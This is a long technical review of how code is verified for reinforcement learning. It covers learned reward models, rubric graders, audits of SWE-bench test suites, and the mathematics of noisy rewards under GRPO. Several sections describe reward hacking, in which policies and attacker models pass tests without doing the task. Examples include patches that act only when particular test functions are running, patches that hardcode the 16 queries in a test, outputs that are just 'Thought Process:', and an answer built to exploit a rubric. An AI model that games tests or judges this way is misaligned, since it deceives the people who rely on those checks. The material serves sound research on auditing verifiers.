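In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took their examples from an ordinary training run with tests. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model, on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with verified tests, and kept the programs it wrote during training. They labelled programs that passed every test as correct and all others as wrong. They also paired some problems with solutions to different problems and labelled those pairs as wrong.

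The reward model learned from pairs of one correct and one wrong program. If it gives them the scores *r*⁺ and *r*⁻, the formula

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻))

turns the difference into a probability that the first program is better. A lead of two points corresponds to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make this probability higher.

On programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for DeepCoder, the finished reward model gave the correct program the higher score in 87.9% of pairs. When it ranked a group of attempts, the top one was correct 79.8% of the time. Its accuracy on new problems may be lower, because its training examples came from the same source.

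Zhu and colleagues then used the scores as a GRPO reward. A program with invalid syntax received 0, and any other program with score *r* received ln(1 + e^*r*), which is always positive. They also trained policies with tests and with two earlier reward models, SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM. The table gives the average share of correct programs on four benchmarks.

| Reward | 8-billion-parameter policy | 14-billion-parameter policy |
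|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96% | 31.79% |
| Tests | 37.01% | 39.12% |
| CodeScaler | 38.56% | 43.35% |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19% | 38.17% |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33% | 35.08% |

A judge trained on test results can outperform the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the judge's finer scores, which still rank the programs in a GRPO group when all of them fail the tests.

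CodeScaler still needs good tests. Another version, which Zhu and colleagues built from problems with automatically generated tests, produced weaker policies on all three benchmarks they compared. Adding 20,000 problems without tests to the smaller policy's training raised its average to 39.60%, only about one percentage point more than with the original 24,000 problems.

Xia and colleagues' *CodeRM-NT* (2026) uses no tests, even to train the reward model. Its training scores come from a tree search that explores different ways to write a program, with a language model as the judge. The model card on Hugging Face compares CodeRM-NT with synthetic unit tests as a reward for five policies. Average scores over six benchmarks were 0.1 to 1.0 points higher with CodeRM-NT. These are small gains over a weak alternative, since the card describes synthetic tests as unreliable. The card gives no accuracy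 for the judge or the reward model, so it is unclear how many of the judge's mistakes the reward model learned.

### Rubrics for each task

A rubric divides the judgment of a program into smaller questions. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores a software project and then writes a rubric for one issue. The criteria cover the scope of the change, the requirements in the issue, the program's expected behaviour, and rules against cheating, such as weakening the tests. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. Another model reads the patch and marks each criterion 1 or 0, and the patch's score is the weighted average of these marks.

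A rubric for the hotel search might weight returning rooms that meet either condition at 3, using placeholders at 2, and leaving unrelated code alone at 1. The safe query with AND would then score 3/6, or 0.5, although it returns the wrong rooms.

Raghavendra and colleagues used existing models in their main experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the rubrics and GPT-5 grading the patches. A patch that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests scored higher than one that failed in 88.6% of random pairs. They also used the scores to choose among 16 patches for each issue:

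| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| Model-written tests | 49.0% |
| A model's direct score for the patch | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 65.6% |

Some low rubric scores reflected problems the tests had missed. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric's objections useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% not useful, and many of these were objections that the patch didn't use one particular fix. In training, such objections would penalise good patches. Raghavendra and colleagues left training with their rubrics as a reward to future work.

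*PrismaCoder* (2026) uses rubric scores as a GRPO reward for programs that produce visual output. It runs each program, gives 0 to any that fails to run or display, and has a model grade the rest on both the code and the result.

A rubric can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write rubrics for questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence. One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The evidence included no prevention trials, but one criterion in the rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest one that explained the lack of evidence scored 36. Across 150 tasks, such exploits succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which model wrote the rubric. None of the tasks involved code, but a rubric for code can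 misstate a requirement in the same way, and a better grader would only apply the wrong criterion more faithfully.

### How often model judges misread code

Model judges can miss details that running the program would reveal. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year, and a model judged them equivalent. One patch called `format`, which the model took for Python's built-in function. But the file had its own `format` function, which expected a date, so the patch would have crashed.

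Ugare and Chandra reduced such mistakes with a template that requires the judge to trace what each test would do. On 170 difficult pairs of patches, the judge's accuracy in predicting whether both patches would get the same test results rose from 78.2% to 88.8%. In another experiment, the judge compared 200 patches with reference patches and was right 93% of the time. The judge could read the tests in both experiments, so this method still needs written tests, though it doesn't run them.

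Without such help, judges err in both directions. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every model it tested underrated human-written code, and that misread statements caused 19% of false negatives. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also reports that models systematically reject code that meets its requirements. But in mathematics, Gupta and Joshi find that model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. Someone building a new judge therefore cannot assume which kind of error it will make.

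### The dispute over judges as rewards

Supporters argue that tests limit what a policy can train on. Test-based rewards need code that runs without outside dependencies, which is very rare in practice, according to *Themis: Training Robust Multilingual Code Reward Models* (a different project from the test generator called Themis). Judges are also fast. In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, choosing the best of eight programs took 0.31 seconds per problem with CodeScaler and 3.20 seconds with CURE, which writes and runs tests. The two methods were about equally accurate.

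Critics reply that a judge may become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) in which a judge's true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger. The paper found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect.

In that experiment, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, assessed different models' answers to mathematics problems. The experiment included no code and did not follow a single policy through training. The results are a good reason to expect judges of code to weaken, but they do not show how fast or how far.

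Policies have exploited judges during training, although the clearest examples are also from outside code. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. After a policy trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The judge's size can also matter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge did worse than one trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

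Evidence on code is mixed. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the larger set of 44,000 problems, training was stable with CodeScaler, but the policy got steadily worse with AceCodeRM. With SkyworkRM, training collapsed as the answers became extremely long. The scores SkyworkRM gave also fell, so training probably broke down rather than the policy learning to exploit the reward model. *ACECODER* (2025), which introduced AceCodeRM, already reported that training with reward models could worsen results, and suggested reward hacking as the cause.

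A judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark did not reliably predict how well a policy trained with it would perform. SkyworkRM scored 73.6 on the code questions in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and AceCodeRM scored 66.9. Yet the policy trained with SkyworkRM was weaker at both model sizes.

Judges seem harder to exploit when they run the program. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team used model judges to reward code for web pages. Policies could exploit judges that only inspected the source code by making their code longer, but a judge that used the finished page in a browser resisted this. The team still concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves.

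*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found that a strong judge of code held up significantly better than a weak one. Refitting a judge's scores to execution results reduced its error on adversarial code from 0.326 to 0.254, but showing the judge a list of its past mistakes made it worse. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) requires a judge to support most rejections with a script that generates an input on which the program should fail. Acceptances come with no such evidence, so this method does less to prevent false positives.

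The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running the code whenever an oracle is available. It recommends using model preferences only for secondary goals, such as the quality of the reasoning, and where possible rewarding those goals only when the code works. CodeScaler's results are a reason to make exceptions, but its training data came from running tests.

### Where the judge gets the intention

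All of these judges can follow the same procedure on every task, but they still depend on the task description. Some of the wrong examples in CodeScaler's training data are solutions to other problems, so it had to learn to compare a program with the task description. The model that writes ten programs for comparison and the agent that writes a rubric also start from the description.

If the description is unclear, the judge has to guess what it means. Raghavendra and colleagues had their agent explore the project because rubrics based on the issue alone often left out the project's conventions and constraints, but a short training task has no project to explore. If the hotel task said only "let visitors search by type or price", it could mean a search that returns rooms matching at least one condition, or a form with two optional filters. A judge that used the second meaning could give the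 AND query full marks. A test that lists the expected rooms would remove the ambiguity because its author has already chosen a meaning.

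## Measuring how often a check is wrong

A test that lists the expected rooms specifies what the hotel task means, but the list may contain mistakes or omit important cases. Before using a check as a reward, its builder needs to know how often it accepts wrong code and how often it rejects correct code. Researchers find out by auditing the check, which means looking for programs it misclassified.

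Audits report several kinds of error rate. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs, 60 of them correct. The tests accept 54 of the correct programs and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. The false-negative rate is 6/60, or 10%, and the false-positive rate is 8/40, or 20%. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is 8/62, or 13%.

That last figure depends on the policy as well as the tests. If a weaker policy gets 20 of 100 programs right and the two error rates stay the same, the tests accept 18 correct programs and 16 wrong ones, so 47% of the accepted programs are wrong. Other audits report the share of hackable tasks, meaning tasks whose tests accept at least one program known to be wrong. A task counts as hackable even if a policy would rarely write such a program.

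### How to audit a test suite

An audit for false positives needs a reference solution for each task. It has five steps:

1. Collect programs that pass the tests. They can come from ordinary attempts, from training data, or from a model told to pass the tests without doing the task.
2. Compare each program's text with the reference solution, ignoring spaces and comments. A program that matches the reference is not an error.
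3. Run the other programs and the reference on new inputs, and record where their outputs differ. Run the reference twice, and drop any input on which its own output changes.
4. Decide whether each difference violates the task.
5. Report the rate together with who or what searched for wrong programs, what the searcher could see, how many attempts it made, and who judged the results.

Suppose two hotel queries pass the tests and differ from the reference in step 3. The first returns the right rooms in a different order, which the task allows. The second uses `<` instead of `<=`, so when the visitor searches for rooms that are doubles or cost up to 100, it leaves out a room of type "single" that costs exactly 100. That room belongs in the list because it meets the price condition, and one condition is enough. Only the second query is a false positive.

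Auditors should also rerun the original tests, because the recorded results can be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which fixing the software that reads test logs changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) applied this procedure to 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, Rajan gave an attacking model the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. The model then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without resolving the issue.

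The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, produced passing patches for 14 tasks. For three of them, every passing patch was the reference fix with at most trivial changes, such as `return None` in place of `return`. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%, that accepted a patch with different behaviour. The June version of the paper counted all 14 and reported 28.6%.

Some of these patches were blatant cheats. One applied its fix only when either of two particular test functions was running. Another set the security options for a database connection only when the file names matched those in the test.

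A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found such patches for an average of 57.8% of the 49 tasks in three separate runs. Each run succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks, but not always the same ones, so 35 tasks (71%) accepted a patch with different behaviour in at least one run. The measured rate therefore rises with the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

The rate also depends on what the attacker can see. It fell to 32.0% when Rajan hid the reference patch from Sonnet 5.5, because the model often returned the correct fix. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the reference, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see part of the reference. The model may have remembered some of these fixes from its training data, or fixing the bug may have been the shortest way to pass. A policy in training does not see the reference either, so 32.0% is the more relevant figure for a reward.

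The sampled tasks were the first in the dataset's order, not a random selection, and came from only 2 of its 12 software projects. Even in a random sample this small, 11 hackable tasks out of 49 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 36%.

### When a different patch is still correct

Rajan's headline rates count any difference from the reference, but a reference patch often reflects choices that the task leaves open. For example, one Django issue requires an empty result when the caller passes an empty list. The reference returns an empty result for every kind of empty collection. One of the passing patches does so only for a list, which still meets the issue's requirement.

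It is often unclear whether a difference in behavior from the reference patch is an error. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches from three coding systems. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with either the generated patch or the reference and fail with the other. It found a difference in 29.6% of the patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

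One undecided patch fixed an error that occurred when a program saved a chart. After the program reloaded the chart, the patch left the chart's drawing surface empty, while the reference kept it available. The issue's only requirement was that saving work.

When some cases are undecided, the error rate can be reported as a range. *Decided or Open?* (2026) examines whether a comparison between repair methods would hold for every possible value of the missing labels. By the same reasoning, the share of the 77 patches that were wrong lies between 29%, if every undecided patch was correct, and 95%, if every undecided patch was wrong.

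Rajan's stricter measure counts a task only if the passing patch and the reference differ on an input that the issue describes.

| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stricter measure excludes many valid alternatives, but it can miss cheating. For example, one patch worked only for a database called `other`, the name used in the test. The probes found no difference on the inputs the issue described, so the stricter count left this task out. A reader who examined Sonnet 4's passing patches found clear cheats on 8 tasks, or 16.3%, between the two automatic rates. Nobody read the 179 patches by Sonnet 5.5 that differed from the reference.

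### Wrong patches in training data

The patches above came from a model that was trying to cheat, but Rajan also audited ordinary patches used for training. The developers of SWE-smith, a collection of software tasks, had trained a coding model to imitate 5,016 records of an agent's work, and they released those records. They kept a record only if its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as a reward that selected the training examples.

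Rajan compared 873 of these patches with their references by running both. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the patches that behaved differently from their references on an input taken from the issue, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them again without seeing the first verdicts.

| What counts as wrong | Patches out of 873 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the reference | 530 | 60.7% |
| A difference on an input from the issue | 169 | 19.4% |
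| Such a difference, judged wrong by either model | 92 | 10.5% |
| Such a difference, judged wrong by the first model | 60 | 6.9% |
| Such a difference, judged wrong by both models | 56 | 6.4% |

The main estimate is 60 patches, or 6.9%. One of them checked for the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 required components. In 15 of the cases that the first model classified as harmless, the passing patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

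The same procedure gave 5.4% on data from R2E-Gym, another training collection. In both cases, models wrote the inputs and made all the judgements about the patches. The reviewing models came from the same family and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with independent human reviewers would be.

### Checking the tests that repair a weak suite

After finding a wrong patch that passes, a builder can add a test to reject it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran them on the reference patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patches. One required a function to decode HTML when its purpose was to encode it. A reward that included these 65 tests would have rejected correct code.

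Another model's checks of the tests were also unreliable. A model judge reported 92 times that a test blocked the wrong patch it was meant to block. Rajan could check 61 of these verdicts by running the test, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference patch, and in 16 it accepted both the reference patch and the wrong one. In one run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

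Rajan later kept only tests that the reference passed and the wrong patch failed. This gave a working test for 290 of the 324 patches in a larger set from the SWE-smith data, all of which models had judged to be wrong.

Even a test that meets both conditions can be too strict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 60 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests but failed a strengthened set. Eight were correct. For seven of these, the new test required an implementation detail that the issue did not mention, such as the name of a helper function.

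### Finding tests that reject correct code

False negatives, where a test rejects a correct program, are harder to prove than false positives. A wrong program that passes a test shows that the test is too weak, but a program that fails may be wrong, so somebody has to compare it with the written task.

OpenAI had software engineers do this for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in at least 59.4% of them:

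- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not request. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
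- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These tasks were selected from the hardest, where unfair tests are most likely. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated how many tasks across all of SWE-bench Verified have overly strict tests. Two language models read each task and its tests and judged whether some reasonable correct solution would fail. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks. On tasks whose tests were already known to be sound or overly strict, the pair had caught 89% of the overly strict cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

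These error rates can be used to correct the estimate. If a share *p* of tasks has overly strict tests, the judges should flag a share

*q* = 0.89*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*).

With *q* at 0.234, *p* = (0.234 − 0.04)/(0.89 − 0.04), or about 23%, so the correction barely changes the estimate. The correction matters much more when errors are rare. If only 2% of tasks had strict tests, the judges would flag 5.7% of tasks, and about two thirds of those flags would be wrong. The known answers also came from clear cases, so the judges may do worse on borderline tasks.

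Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through, so for comparison they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% then passed. The gap supports the judges' flags, but it doesn't show that all the patches in the 61% are correct.

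Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. For each suspicious requirement in a test, a model wrote a "witness", a patch that followed the issue but handled that detail differently. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected a witness that the models considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that rejected a correct fix.

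Unfair tests were more common in tasks that looked difficult. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a nine-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had unfair tests that the researchers could not fix by clarifying the issue, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A pass rate of zero may therefore be due more to unfair tests than to a weak policy.

Unlike most of these audits, this one included a small blind check by people, in which two of the authors found most, but not all, of the models' verdicts right. They agreed that the issue left open 33 of the 45 flagged requirements they examined. Of 15 patches that the models had called false positives, one author judged 10 wrong and the other judged 12 wrong.

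### SWE-bench Pro before and after its repair

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

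Most of the "broken" categories describe tests or instructions that make correct solutions fail, but one describes tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose that category as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours.

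| Main problem | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions reveal the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Many of the repairs to the 480 tasks only narrowed which tests the software ran or corrected how it read their results, so 480 is not the number of tasks that gave wrong verdicts.

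When a test required something unstated, the engineers usually changed the instructions rather than the test. In one task, the program had to name an application after its folder. Models reported `Sample.app`, as the instructions implied, but the test expected `Sample`, so the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept a change only if that solution passed.

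This procedure guards well against false negatives. Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained in the repaired benchmark. The procedure is much less effective against false positives, because the engineers wrote no new tests and could only retire the weakly tested tasks they noticed.

Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model made one attempt at each task with the information an agent normally has and another with access to the tests as well. On 23 tasks, it produced a wrong patch that passed the tests. One such patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. For each wrong patch, Rajan produced a further test that the patch failed and the reference passed. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but it remained unclear after the audit whether the patch was correct, so the share of hackable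 tasks in the sample could be as high as 58%.

### Passing runs that miss a requirement

The attack shows what the tests would accept, but not how often coding agents submit wrong patches in normal use. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,487 passing runs by leading models on five benchmarks. For each run, an agent lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. Each new test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch. A second agent rejects tests that check something the task does not require. If at least one valid test remains, the run counts as refuted.

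TestJack refuted 1,545 runs, or 34.4%. One of them produced a patch for a music server that had to store the location of each album's images. The benchmark's test checked only that the program found a file called `cover.jpg`, so the patch passed without creating the database column for those locations.

Some requirements are implied but not written down. TestJack refutes a run for missing one only if at most half of the models miss it. In one task, a monitoring program had to report recovery after two successful checks. The reference reset its success counter to 0 before reporting, while all seven passing patches reported 2. The instructions didn't specify which value was right, so TestJack attributed the mismatch to the instructions rather than the patches.

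The overall rate hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, before its repair | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

Most of the runs came from DeepSWE, and without them the overall rate would be 18.6%. DeepSWE's tests were written by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old code changes, so writing tests from scratch does not guarantee that they cover the task.

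### Why the rates differ

Some of the differences come from how each study chose its sample. OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, which raises the share with unfair tests. TestJack and the training-data audit started from patches that had already passed, so they could find only false positives.

The measured error rate depends just as much on who writes the programs. On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack refuted 7.6% of ordinary passing runs, while Sonnet 5.5 could find a passing patch with different behaviour for 57.8% of the tasks in Rajan's sample. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of patches and the second is a share of tasks. A test suite can have a gap that ordinary attempts seldom hit but a determined attacker finds quickly. When the tests serve as a reward, the first figure describes the errors at the start of training, and the second shows how much opportunity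 a policy has to exploit the tests later.

The definition of "wrong" can change the result even more. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym and counted a passing patch as wrong only if two models rejected it and a test showed that it broke something that had worked before. They found that 26.1% of the distinct passing patches met this definition, and another 37.3% remained undecided. The definition left out patches that broke nothing but fixed only part of the problem.

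Estimates differ most on DeepSWE. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from its public leaderboard and found that 542, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two models agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9%. *TestJack* had refuted 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE. The two audits covered different models and versions of the benchmark, and Rajan left out tasks that the maintainers had already fixed or excluded. But Rajan's figures for a single set of patches still range from 0.9% to 40%, depending on how much proof of an error the audit requires.

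## Predicting what a check's errors do to training

An audit measures how often a check is wrong, but the error rate alone is not enough to predict how the check will affect a policy trained on it. Of two verifiers with the same error rate, one may slow training slightly while the other trains the policy to fail. The effect depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

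### Random errors weaken the reward

Let *a* be a verifier's false-positive rate and *b* its false-negative rate, and let the true reward *r* be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the verifier gives a wrong program a reward of *a* and a correct one a reward of 1 − *b*. One formula covers both cases:

expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *r*

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, build their analysis on this formula. The term *a* is the same for every program, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. What remains is the true difference between the programs, multiplied by

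*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

The Youden index, *J*, is the share of correct code that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong code that it accepts. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that accepts code at random has a *J* of 0. If *J* is negative, the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong code than of correct code.

Take a verifier with *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.05, so that *J* = 0.80, and let the policy write 100 programs for each of two tasks:

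| | Easier task, 30% correct | Harder task, 2% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 28.5 | 1.9 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 27% | 89% |
| *J* | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On the harder task, nearly nine in ten rewards go to wrong programs, but GRPO still makes correct programs more likely. This is because a correct program receives 0.95 on average, far above the mean reward of 0.166, while a wrong one receives 0.15, slightly below the mean.

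The push is much weaker than *J* alone would imply, however, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a perfect verifier, rewards on the harder task would be rare and their standard deviation small, so a correct program's average advantage would be 7.1 higher than a wrong one's. False positives make rewards more common and raise the standard deviation, which cuts this gap to 2.2. The verifier's errors thus shrink the gap by about 70% on the harder task, compared with 25% on the easier one. These figures assume large groups.

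Chance matters more in small groups. If 2% of programs are correct, a group of eight contains no correct program 85% of the time. A perfect verifier would give all eight a reward of 0 and leave the policy unchanged. The verifier above accepts at least one of the eight in 73% of such groups, and GRPO then reinforces a wrong program. When the errors are random, GRPO reinforces different wrong programs from one group to the next, so these mistaken updates tend to average out.

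### When training makes the policy worse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors change a policy over time. In the simplest version of their model, *p* is the probability that the policy writes a wrong program, *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the reward. The probability then changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

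When the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, everything on the right side of the formula except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether wrong programs become more or less common. They become rarer if *J* is above 0 and more common until they dominate if it is below 0. If *J* is exactly 0, there is no systematic change. The formula also gives no change when *p* is 1, because the policy then never writes a correct program that training could reinforce.

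To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the problems' test results as the truth and flipped them at random at chosen rates. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change in percentage points |
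|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The policy improved whenever *J* was above 0, barely changed at 0 and collapsed just below it. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*. One explanation is the standard deviation. For a task that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, about its accuracy before training, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong programs is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Late in training, when most programs are correct, the same equation gives a larger gap with only false positives.

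According to the equation, random errors with a positive *J* only delay learning. At *J* = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The experiment was too short to confirm that the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

They probably wouldn't catch up under a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues left out of their runs. With the penalty, training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that random errors then lower the final accuracy, although it stays above the starting accuracy as long as *J* is positive. Longer training can't recover the lost accuracy.

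### Four ways to distribute the same errors

*J* also leaves out how errors cluster. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on MBPP's short Python tasks. The reward was the share of tests passed. For each task, the results form a grid with one row for each program and one column for each test. Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of the results in four different ways, which makes *J* 0.80 for each individual result in every case:

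| What they flipped together | Best score on validation tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 |
| All of one program's results | 0.864 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 |

Flipping the whole grid for one group in ten does surprisingly little damage. It reverses every advantage in that group, which pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but the other nine groups push it in the right one, so 80% of the push remains on average. Flipping individual results or programs can instead scramble the ranking within a group. Three of the noisy settings had only two runs each, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

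Plesner and colleagues tested higher noise rates mainly by flipping whole grids. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it covers only variation between runs on the same 90 validation tasks. At 40%, the best score was 8.3 points lower than with clean rewards.

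At 50% noise, *J* is 0, yet the policy's best score averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Plesner and colleagues did not corrupt the part of the reward that penalizes answers without a properly marked code block, so some of the improvement in their other noisy runs may also come from learning the format.

They then replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the verifier, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end of training, while the reward from the verifier kept rising. The policy may have learned to write incorrect programs that the smaller verifier accepted, but one run with each verifier isn't enough to establish the cause.

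### Errors that follow a pattern

The flipped results in these experiments were random, and Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a task came up. Real test suites repeat the same errors. For example, a hotel test that passes whether the query uses AND or OR accepts the wrong query on every run, so the error never averages out.

An overall error rate can hide differences between tasks that affect training. Suppose a verifier has a false-negative rate of 5% on every task and an overall false-positive rate of 15%. It might accept 15% of the wrong programs on every task. Or, if each task has equally many wrong programs, it might accept all of them on 15% of the tasks and none on the rest. The overall *J* (1 minus both error rates) is 0.80 in either case. But in the second case, *J* is 0.95 on most tasks and −0.05 on the other 15%, where training favours wrong programs.

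In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on a property of the question or the answer. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a property, so the verifier's error rate can change during training. To study this, they added errors of their own design to a correct verifier. They used arithmetic tasks such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 instead of code because a program can check the answers exactly.

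The models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B each got about 20% of answers correct before training. The table gives the share of new problems each solved on the first attempt after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Pattern during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
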